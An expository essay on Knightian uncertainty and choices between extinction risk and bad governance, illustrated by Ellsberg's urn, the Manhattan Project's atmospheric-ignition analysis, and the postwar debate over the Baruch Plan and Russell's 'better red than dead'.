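# Knightian uncertainty about future technology and the choice between extinction risk and bad governance

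## Risk, uncertainty and the choice between two dangers

Knightian uncertainty is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes of a choice but have no well-founded probabilities for them. It is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) contrasted it with risk, where people know the probabilities or can estimate them well. Economists and policy analysts also call it "deep uncertainty".

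New technology often leaves governments in this position, and some of their hardest decisions involve two dangers. Extinction risk is the chance that a technology or policy leads to the death of all humans. Governance risk is the chance of tyranny or lasting misrule, including misrule by powers that people set up to prevent a catastrophe. Reducing one danger can increase the other. For example, a world authority strong enough to suppress a dangerous invention might also be strong enough to rule badly for centuries. When nobody can say how likely extinction is, the right choice depends partly on what kind of uncertainty this is, a question economists have argued about for a century.

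### Knight and Keynes

Knight wanted to explain why some businesses earn a profit when perfect competition should push prices down to cost. He argued that profit comes from dangers nobody can measure, since businesses can treat measurable losses as costs. A champagne producer who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting, for example, includes the loss in the price. Similarly, no one can tell which building will burn, but a fire insurer that covers thousands of buildings knows roughly how many will.

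Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability. A person can calculate it, as with a perfect die, or count past cases, as with fires. When neither is possible, a person can only estimate. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer will have an opinion about the odds, and probably about how far to trust that opinion, but there are too few similar decisions to check either against. Knight used the word "uncertainty" only for this kind of case.

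Knight also conceded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is at issue, because people turn their estimate into a fraction and feel towards it as they would towards any other odds. He doubted that intelligent people often see a case as wholly isolated, but he allowed one exception, a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. A decision that risks human extinction looks very much like that exception. So Knight's book gives little support to the idea that an unmeasurable danger of extinction calls for a special rule, and anyone who defends that idea needs other arguments.

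The best-known statement of the distinction is by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. It comes from a journal article of February 1937, *The General Theory of Employment*, though writers sometimes date it to 1921, the year of Knight's book. Keynes (1937) did not count roulette as uncertain in his sense, and he considered life expectancy and the weather only slightly or moderately so. Of real uncertainties he wrote, "We simply do not know," and he thought science offers no basis for calculating their probabilities. His examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, the obsolescence of a new invention and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970.

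Keynes added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had behind them "a good Benthamite calculation", a sum of advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had proposed judging acts by adding up pleasures and pains. Keynes accused the economic theory of his day of being one of the "pretty, polite techniques" by which people avoid noticing how little they know about the future.

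### Whether every choice reveals a probability

Other theorists held that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty disappears once probability means a degree of belief, which a person's bets reveal. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey connected a probability of 1/3 with the kind of belief that would lead someone to bet at 2 to 1. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage developed this into a full theory, listing axioms for consistent choice and proving that anyone who obeys them acts as if they had a probability for every event. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, explained that if people's bets were orderly enough, an observer could infer their probabilities even for events with no statistics behind them, and much of Knight's uncertainty, perhaps all of it, would become risk.

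The economist Milton Friedman fully accepted that result. SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty* quotes his explanation that he left out Knight's distinction "because I do not believe it is valid". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had independently reached a similar theory of probability, and *De Finetti on Uncertainty* notes that risk and uncertainty become indistinguishable under this approach.

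This view is persuasive for public decisions, because a government can't avoid choosing. Suppose officials allow a project that might cause a disaster they consider a thousand times as bad as the project's benefits are good. They are acting as though the chance of disaster were below about one in a thousand, even if they insist that the chance is unknowable.

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the standard reply in 1983. He said that a political scientist, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy rather than a dictatorship in the year 3000, but he doubted that anyone would even contemplate acting on it. We would learn something about the political scientist from the figure and next to nothing about Norway. The one-in-a-thousand figure above is worse still, because an observer derives it from the officials' decision, so it can't also be their reason for deciding. Savage's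 followers can answer that the numbers are still useful for checking whether a person's choices are consistent, and that choices that no probabilities could justify look like a mistake. Ellsberg asked whether they always are.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, a strategic analyst at the American defence think tank RAND Corporation, looked for situations in which sensible people knowingly break Savage's axioms. *Introduction* (Weisbach, 2015), the opening essay of a law journal issue on deep uncertainty, works through the most famous one with the colours changed. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are yellow, and the other sixty are red or black in a proportion the player doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball. The player chooses between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D.

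| Bet | Yellow (30 balls) | Red (0 to 60) | Black (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | nothing | nothing | exactly 1/3 |
| B | nothing | $100 | nothing | 0 to 2/3 |
| C | $100 | nothing | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| D | nothing | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

Ellsberg hypothesized that many people prefer A to B and D to C because A and D have known odds. No probabilities fit both choices. Someone who goes by probabilities and prefers A to B must think that the probability of red, *r*, is less than 1/3. If *b* is the probability of black, bet C wins with probability 1/3 + *b* and bet D with probability *r* + *b*, so someone who prefers D to C must think that *r* is more than 1/3.

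These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an event should not affect the choice between two options that pay the same if it occurs. A and B both pay nothing on black, and C and D both pay $100 on black. If we ignore the black column, C is the same bet as A, and D is the same as B, so a player who takes A ought to take C. Savage's example was a man thinking of buying a property before an election. If he would buy it whether the Democrats or the Republicans won, he has no reason to wait for the result.

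Economists use the term ambiguity aversion for a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Ellsberg thought it reasonable because people would correct a mere mistake once someone explained the problem, and he reported that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, had reconsidered their choices and kept them. He concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, although they are deliberate and follow a simple rule. The finding also undercuts Knight's concession that, in a single case, a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the chances were even. In a simpler version of the experiment, Ellsberg expected players to prefer a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to the same bet on an urn with an unknown mix, whichever colour paid.

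The experimental evidence is weaker than the fame of the example suggests. Researchers have reproduced the result with students, children and even monkeys, but Weisbach reports a review by Stefan Trautmann that found serious problems. When the same subjects faced two versions of the experiment, only about 12 percent were ambiguity averse, and more than 60 percent chose almost at random. The aversion disappeared when experimenters removed the fear of looking foolish. When the choices involved losses or unlikely events, subjects showed no aversion and sometimes sought ambiguity out. Extinction is a loss, and perhaps an unlikely one, so the urn experiment is weak evidence of how people feel about it. Weisbach also asks whether citizens who dislike ambiguity would want their officials to share that dislike, since it can lead people to turn down good bets.

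Ellsberg's point about rationality still holds. A careful person can fully understand the sure-thing principle and still decline to treat unknown odds like known ones. Economists have since developed formal decision rules for people who know only a range of probabilities.

### From risk to ignorance

Knight's two categories are too coarse for most questions about technology, and it helps to have four.

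*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts artificial intelligence with a new drug that might damage the liver, which is a case of risk. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does. They still need to learn how often a given dose causes it, and they can measure that in trials.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases where the probability lies in a known range and there is no reason to favour any point in it. Ageing nuclear warheads are probably an example. The United States has not tested one since 1992, so the agency that certifies them has to rely on simulations. Weisbach lists this simply as deep uncertainty, but the old tests and the simulations presumably rule out the extremes. A range can be enough to make a decision. If a safety rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150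 million and $5 billion, officials can approve it without any probabilities.

Under pure uncertainty, no one can give a useful range of probabilities. Regulators of buried nuclear waste can easily describe a leak, but some of the material has a half-life of hundreds of thousands of years, and no one can model a storage site over that time. Pure uncertainty differs from bounded uncertainty in degree. A range of 1.99 to 2 percent is practically a known risk, while a range of 1 to 99 percent is barely more useful than no range at all.

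Under ignorance, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Knight touched on this when he mentioned events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. Carpenter and colleagues put frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) in this category because many of its possible harms have never happened and nobody has yet imagined them.

Extinction falls between pure uncertainty and ignorance, because the outcome is easy to name but the routes to it are hard to list. The true probability of extinction covers every route, including those nobody has thought of, so an analyst who counts only the familiar ones has at best a lower bound. Ignorance about the routes therefore leads to pure uncertainty about the outcome.

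### Why the future of technology is so hard to estimate

One difficulty is that the important events don't repeat. Insurers can manage fire risk by grouping buildings, but there is no group of human extinctions to count. Knight pointed out that nothing is wholly unique, so one can always form a class by stretching the idea of similarity. For example, one could count all past inventions and note that none of them killed everyone. But the choice of class then determines the answer. Most of those inventions were harmless devices, and if one counts only inventions that could plausibly kill everyone, very few cases remain. In any such class, humanity survived every past case.

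Inventions also interact. *Dark Speculation* opens with a remark by the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl that a good story should predict the traffic jam, not just the automobile. Studying a single car would not reveal the jam, which comes from the combination of many cars, the roads and people's working hours. The number of possible combinations grows fast as technologies are added, and twenty new technologies make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more.

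The most general argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argues that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational methods what people will discover only later, since anyone who could state the discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new discoveries. For example, a forecaster would have to invent an unknown weapon to describe in detail how it works. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening essay to a set of papers on severe uncertainty in science, cite the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's related point that the questions future scientists will ask are as unpredictable as their answers. They infer that probabilistic methods of risk assessment may soon stop applying.

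That inference goes beyond what Popper's argument supports. An engineer may have good grounds for expecting batteries to get cheaper without knowing which discovery will make them so, and physics rules out some disasters. Popper's argument gives strong reason to doubt that we can predict which dangers will appear, but weaker reason to doubt that we can predict how much danger there will be overall.

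As knowledge grows, ignorance can also turn into uncertainty, and uncertainty into risk, which is a reason to wait wherever waiting does little harm. To speed this up, Carpenter and colleagues propose that some teams write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters then assign probabilities and losses to them. They base this on an exercise in which American insurers under a federal terrorism insurance programme estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The proposal would lengthen the list of known dangers, but the underwriters' probabilities for events without precedent would still be estimates in Knight's sense, and Elster's doubt about the Norwegian forecast applies to them too.

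### Two options and two disasters

Choices between extinction risk and governance risk, from the first atomic bomb to proposals to halt the development of superintelligence, have a common structure. One option leaves open the worse disaster, whose probability is unclear. The other guards against that disaster but risks a lesser one that seems more likely and easier to understand.

Two rules for such choices are common. One is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The other, maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

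In the simplest version, each option carries the risk of only one of the disasters. Suppose the graver disaster has probability *p* and does harm *G*, and the lesser one has probability *q* and does harm *L*. The two options are equally good by expected value when *pG* = *qL*, so the break-even value of *p* is *qL*/*G*. If *G* is enormous, this value may be very small, and a wide range for *p* will often include it. Expected value then cannot rank the options without a specific figure for *p*. Maximin can, but it favours guarding against the graver disaster however unlikely that disaster is, which is why its defenders attach conditions to its use.

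The phrase "seems likelier" also needs care because the feared outcome is often lock-in, a political order that becomes practically impossible to reverse. History contains many tyrannies from which one might estimate the chance of another, but no case of lock-in on a world scale. Elster chose a question about government as his example of a worthless probability. Real options can also involve both dangers. A tyranny that came to power by promising to prevent extinction could still cause it by mistake, and an unchecked technology could help a tyrant as easily as it could kill everyone.

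## The Manhattan Project: igniting the atmosphere or losing to Nazi Germany

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb faced an early version of this choice. In summer 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. They were planning a fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy.

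Teller asked what such an explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can also fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that the question "caused great excitement".

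### Compton's choice

Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton was a Nobel laureate and the leading expert on how very hot gases cool. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men discussed the problem at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan.

The other danger was that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in 1938, and *The atomic bomb* (2026) notes that many of the Manhattan Project's scientists were Jewish refugees from Nazi persecution. Even so, Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

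Taken literally, that is maximin. Extinction is the worst outcome, so any chance of it would rule out the bomb, however likely a Nazi victory might be. But Compton didn't stop the project. He and Oppenheimer agreed that they needed more experiments to make sure the air would not ignite. They could continue because calculations and laboratory work carried no risk of ignition, so the choice could wait until there was a bomb to test. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded memoirs, Teller remembered that Compton even used the danger as one of his main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate laboratory.

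### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story, three in a million, comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. As Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells it, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below that number, and the scientists' estimate was below it.

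There are good reasons to doubt this. Many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Buck had no scientific training, and Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's 1976 reply to a physicist who had revived the story: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe also said that Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the matter. Accounts also differ on the figure. Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

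If Compton did set such a threshold, it contradicts the sentence in the memoir, which rules out any acceptable chance. A threshold is a break-even probability, so it implies a view about how much worse extinction is than Nazi rule. Suppose giving up the bomb would have raised the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points. Then three in a million is the break-even point only if extinction is about 33,000 times as bad as that victory. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. The threshold looks reasonable if only those deaths count, but far too lax if the loss of all later generations matters as well.

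The Nazi danger was also harder to judge than it seemed. According to Nautilus, the German physicists doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and their government put its money into rockets. The ignition question came up in Germany too, when Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might go on without limit. He got no clear answer. Hitler joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but fear of ignition was not why the German project stalled.

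Germany had already surrendered when the first test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. Anyone who had accepted a small chance of extinction only to prevent a Nazi victory should have reconsidered. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, an internet forum post, asks readers to imagine doing so in April 1945, when Germany was close to defeat. One argument it gives for testing is that the Soviet Union would presumably explode a bomb eventually, so an American refusal would only have delayed the danger unless governments agreed on a ban.

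### Energy gained and energy lost

Bethe worked through Teller's idea soon after hearing it and found it "incredibly unlikely" that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Konopinski and Teller later studied the question more thoroughly at Los Alamos, and in 1946, a year after Trinity, they and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report, LA-602.

A fire spreads only if burning material heats its surroundings faster than they cool, so the three authors compared the two rates. They worried most about the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so the authors chose assumptions that would exaggerate the danger. They assumed that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV and, in the more pessimistic of two versions, that nuclei fuse whenever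 they touch.

The loss comes from radiation. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, and hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. They found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature. But they warned that it falls quickly as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV (quoted in Wiescher, *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*).

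The factor of 1.6 is small, but it applies at 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a bomb at a few million degrees, more than ten thousand times lower. To start a reaction that could spread, a bomb would also have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius. Bringing that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. Compton scattering would further protect against ignition in a larger fireball, because X-rays would collide with electrons on the way out and carry off more of the electrons' energy.

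The physicists turned Knightian uncertainty into something close to risk by finding an upper limit on how readily nitrogen fuses and showing that the air would not burn even at that limit. They still didn't know the true value, and they never produced a probability of ignition. They didn't need the true value, just as one can justify a safety rule without knowing its exact benefits if even the lowest estimate exceeds its cost.

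It is less clear how certain this made them. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee shortly after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", which is weaker than the "simply impossible" of 1976. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. LA-602 ends by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that, without measurements, nobody could rule out ignition before Trinity.

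In the 1950s, Alexander Zucker and colleagues at Oak Ridge measured how readily nitrogen fuses and found that it fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. The government had paid for their accelerator partly for this purpose, but for security reasons nobody told Zucker directly why the data mattered.

### How far to trust a calculation

Bethe's confidence and the doubts about it are easier to reconcile with a formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that scientists who calculate the probability of a disaster are really giving its probability on the condition that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

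P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument has a flaw.

Suppose that experts calculate a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. Their argument looks very solid, so we put the chance that it is flawed at one in 1,000. Disaster would be unlikely even then, so we put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in 1,000 too. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

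When physicists conclude that a disaster is impossible, its probability is zero if their argument is sound, but may not be if the argument is flawed. So Bethe could be right that a sound argument leaves no probability of ignition, while someone in 1945 could still reasonably assign it some probability. If the chance of a flaw was one in 1,000, Compton's reported threshold of three in a million would have permitted the test only if the chance of ignition, given a flaw, was below three in 1,000.

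Flaws are fairly common in published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That rate is a rough guide to the chance that the ignition argument was flawed. Some of the best physicists in the world had checked the argument and had a very strong motive to get it right, which suggests a lower chance. But many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate understates how common flaws are.

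The flaw can lie in the underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out radioactivity, which had not yet been discovered. Ord and colleagues take their example of a failed model from the bomb designers.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was designed at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had ruled out igniting the atmosphere. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the relevant nuclear theory but had left out the reactions of lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel. Those reactions supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

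Castle Bravo is strong evidence that experts can make large mistakes in a mature science when they know that lives are at stake. It is weaker evidence about LA-602, because Bravo's designers wanted to predict the yield as closely as possible, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overstated the danger. Overstating the danger protects against errors in quantities known to be uncertain, but not against a reaction that nobody has thought to include, which was the mistake at Castle Bravo. LA-602 acknowledges this gap when it mentions the distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way.

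Calculations about particle colliders have had similar problems. Physicists put the chance that an American collider would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3 percent. The argument did have a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was lower than the original, so a flawed argument for safety doesn't necessarily mean danger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below one in 10⁴⁰ that another collider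 would destroy the Earth with a black hole, a number so small that the only risk worth discussing is an error in the argument.

Predictions of bomb yields can be wrong in either direction. Five weeks after Castle Bravo, another device in the same series produced 110 kilotons instead of the expected megaton. Critics could therefore object that a mistake is just as likely to mean that the danger is lower than the experts think. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

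They say the argument doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. No plausible mechanism connects the pencil with a disaster, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause one, and the two chances cancel out. Teller's question was different because he had a mechanism by which the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

Although any argument might be flawed, independent arguments can each cover the cases in which the others fail. In July 1945, the case against a bomb igniting the atmosphere rested almost entirely on theory. It now includes the Oak Ridge measurements, a 1979 analysis by Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Livermore laboratory, and the Soviet test of a 50-megaton bomb in 1961.

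Ord and colleagues accept that their argument might be wrong too. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that we should take the experts' estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10 percent raises the combined estimate to about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the experts' figure.

The weakest part of the method is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong. Past errors give some idea of how often arguments fail, but to estimate this probability we would have to know what the experts had missed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for the collider. In 1945 a physicist could have defended one in 1,000 or one in a million for ignition, and the total would have changed by a factor of a thousand. The calculation had removed most of the Knightian uncertainty about nitrogen, and the remaining uncertainty was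 about mistakes the physicists might have made.

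## World government, Soviet rule or nuclear war: the debate of 1945 to 1962

Nobody could calculate whether governments would fight a nuclear war in the way that physicists could calculate whether an atomic bomb would set the air on fire. After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many people expected the next major war to destroy cities and kill millions, and some doubted that humanity would survive it. Every proposal for preventing that war had its own political danger. A world authority might serve whichever country dominated it. Threatening the Soviet Union might start a war, and giving way to it might leave the whole world under a dictatorship.

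### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that the United States would give up its monopoly of the atomic bomb on certain conditions. He said the commission had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead, and warned that failure would make every man "the slave of fear" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

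His plan was a harsher version of one that Oppenheimer and other consultants had written for the State Department that March. The consultants thought inspection alone would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would control all the raw materials for bombs, run every dangerous plant itself and license the safe ones, such as power stations. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have depended more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

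Baruch left mining and refining to private companies and emphasized punishment. Under his plan, a country that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly an atomic attack. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their veto over atomic matters.

The veto hardly mattered, since other countries could go to war with a violator whatever the Security Council decided, but it became the main public quarrel. The order of the plan's steps mattered much more. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and ended with the Americans giving up their bombs. The United States could therefore learn where the Soviet uranium was and then withdraw, having conceded very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that his government was asking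 the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. Governments would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

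Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Officials in Washington wanted atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. But they are reasoning from a single case, and they had much less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking.

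Americans worried about Soviet domination, but D. V. Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice. The United States and its allies did dominate the United Nations. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan as a safeguard against nuclear war, but to the Soviet government that safeguard meant accepting something like foreign rule.

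### How long the monopoly would last

American interest in a deal depended partly on how long the Soviet Union was expected to need to build a bomb. The United States could wait if that would take decades, but if it would take only a few years, the American monopoly would soon be worth much less in negotiations.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to take a long time to build an atomic bomb. He believed that it lacked high-grade uranium and the skill to use poor ore, and in 1948 he described the gap between the two countries' industries as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Groves persuaded President Truman that the American atomic monopoly would last. One American war plan assumed that it would probably continue until 1956, and Baruch's team expected the United States to stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades.

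Scientists gave much shorter estimates. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In June 1945 seven Manhattan Project scientists sent the secretary of war the Franck Report, which put the American lead at three or four years from the first demonstration of the bomb. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell quotes the report with admiration in *Has Man a Future?* (1961). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

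Both forecasts were estimates in Knight's sense. The scientists' estimate was better mainly because they were right about particular facts. The basic physics was already public, and Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union could get good ore. Secrecy rules kept the scientists from arguing the point openly with Groves, who could always answer that his critics hadn't seen what he had seen. The scientists may also have been lucky, because the Soviet Union had help from spies and from an official American account of the project, which Groves had supported publishing. Russell, however, thought the spies had saved very little time.

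Scientists were right about the date but not about everything else. Oppenheimer's group had placed much of its hope in "denaturing", adding another isotope to reactor fuel to make it hard to make a bomb from. Its members admitted that the method wasn't foolproof, other scientists criticised it at once, and it never worked as they had hoped.

Groves's error weakened the case for a treaty, since officials who expected to stay ahead saw little reason to make concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that it also weakened the case for attacking the Soviet Union before it acquired the bomb in 1949.

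### Russell's change of mind

Russell first supported one of these responses and later supported something close to its opposite. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that "either war stops or else the whole of civilized mankind stops". He also predicted that the Soviet Union would have equally good bombs within a few years.

Bertrand Russell supported the Baruch Plan and was willing to use pressure to get it accepted. The Harvard Crimson quotes his later explanation, from *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), that it would have been worth threatening war, if necessary, on the single issue of international control. He wanted to prevent a later war in which both sides could cause a worldwide disaster. A listener at one of his speeches remembered him calling for an American nuclear attack while the Soviet Union still had no bomb. Scholars disagree about how far he was prepared to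 go.

The argument accepts a smaller disaster to prevent a larger one, so it depends largely on how small the first would be and whether it would prevent the second. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that a war at that time would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of people in allied countries. The Soviet army would probably have occupied Europe for at least a year. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners struggled to find targets, so an attack might have started a war without stopping the Soviet Union from building a bomb. According to the listener, Russell also assumed that the two superpowers would eventually fight a far worse war, which never happened.

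After 1949, threatening war meant threatening a nuclear war between two armed sides, so the old argument no longer applied. In *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, Bone uses Russell's drafts and letters to show that his views changed slowly. In late 1955 Russell still thought that nuclear weapons on both sides were keeping the peace. But Stalin's death in 1953 and the Castle Bravo test in 1954 made him less hostile to the Soviet Union and more afraid of the bomb. By 1961 he was arguing that even worldwide Communist rule would be better than human extinction.

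People summed up this view as "better red than dead". The slogan can be read as a comparison, that extinction is worse than Soviet rule, or as a policy of giving in. The *Crimson* points out that Russell's 1959 book nowhere advocates surrender, and much of the quarrel that followed arose because people treated the comparison as the policy.

### Which disaster is worse

Russell ranked extinction as worse than tyranny mainly because people can recover from tyranny. Dreadful tyrannies had existed before, and in time people had reformed them or swept them away. "While men continue to exist," he wrote, "improvement is possible." He applied the same argument to Communists who might prefer extinction to a capitalist world.

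The German philosopher Karl Jaspers found the two dangers harder to rank. In a 1958 book published in English as *The Future of Mankind*, he argued that the bomb destroys life and totalitarian rule destroys what makes it worth living. If he was right, surviving under such a regime would preserve very little of value.

According to *To the Summit—Reluctantly*, an editorial in the journal *Worldview*, Jaspers's former student Hannah Arendt said that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race. This distinction is an argument against using Jaspers's claim to justify a nuclear war. Russell similarly asked what right either side had to kill people in neutral countries over the quarrel, when many in India and Africa wanted no part in it.

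Jaspers's claim also depends on an assumption about how long the dictatorship would last. Suppose that humanity could otherwise live well for another 10,000 years, and that a world dictatorship would last for 200 of them. Even if life under it were worth nothing, the loss would be only 2 percent of the loss from extinction. The dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction only if it were likely to last much longer or if life under it were much worse than no life at all. Even a 10 percent chance that it never ends, however, would raise the expected loss from 2 percent to nearly 12 percent.

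The American philosopher Sidney Hook attacked Russell on the question of permanence. The two men had argued in the magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. Hook's July article there was titled "Bertrand Russell Retreats", according to BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's correspondence. Hook returned to the subject in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a symposium in the quarterly *Partisan Review* to which Arendt and 13 other writers also contributed.

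Hook (1962) gave several reasons why a worldwide Communist dictatorship would be harder to overthrow than Hitler's. Free or hostile countries had still existed outside Hitler's control. A Communist government would set up false resistance groups to catch its opponents. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could order a town to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. People who had already surrendered to save their lives would find it very hard to refuse.

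This is a strong reply, because every tyranny on Russell's list had ended in a world with other governments. It amounts to an early argument about lock-in. Russell's own historical example was no better suited to the question. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* he recalls pointing out that the horrible times of Genghis Khan and the admirable times of Kublai Khan were only a generation apart. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side, that no definite conclusion was possible, and that his own preference for hope was "not a logical argument".

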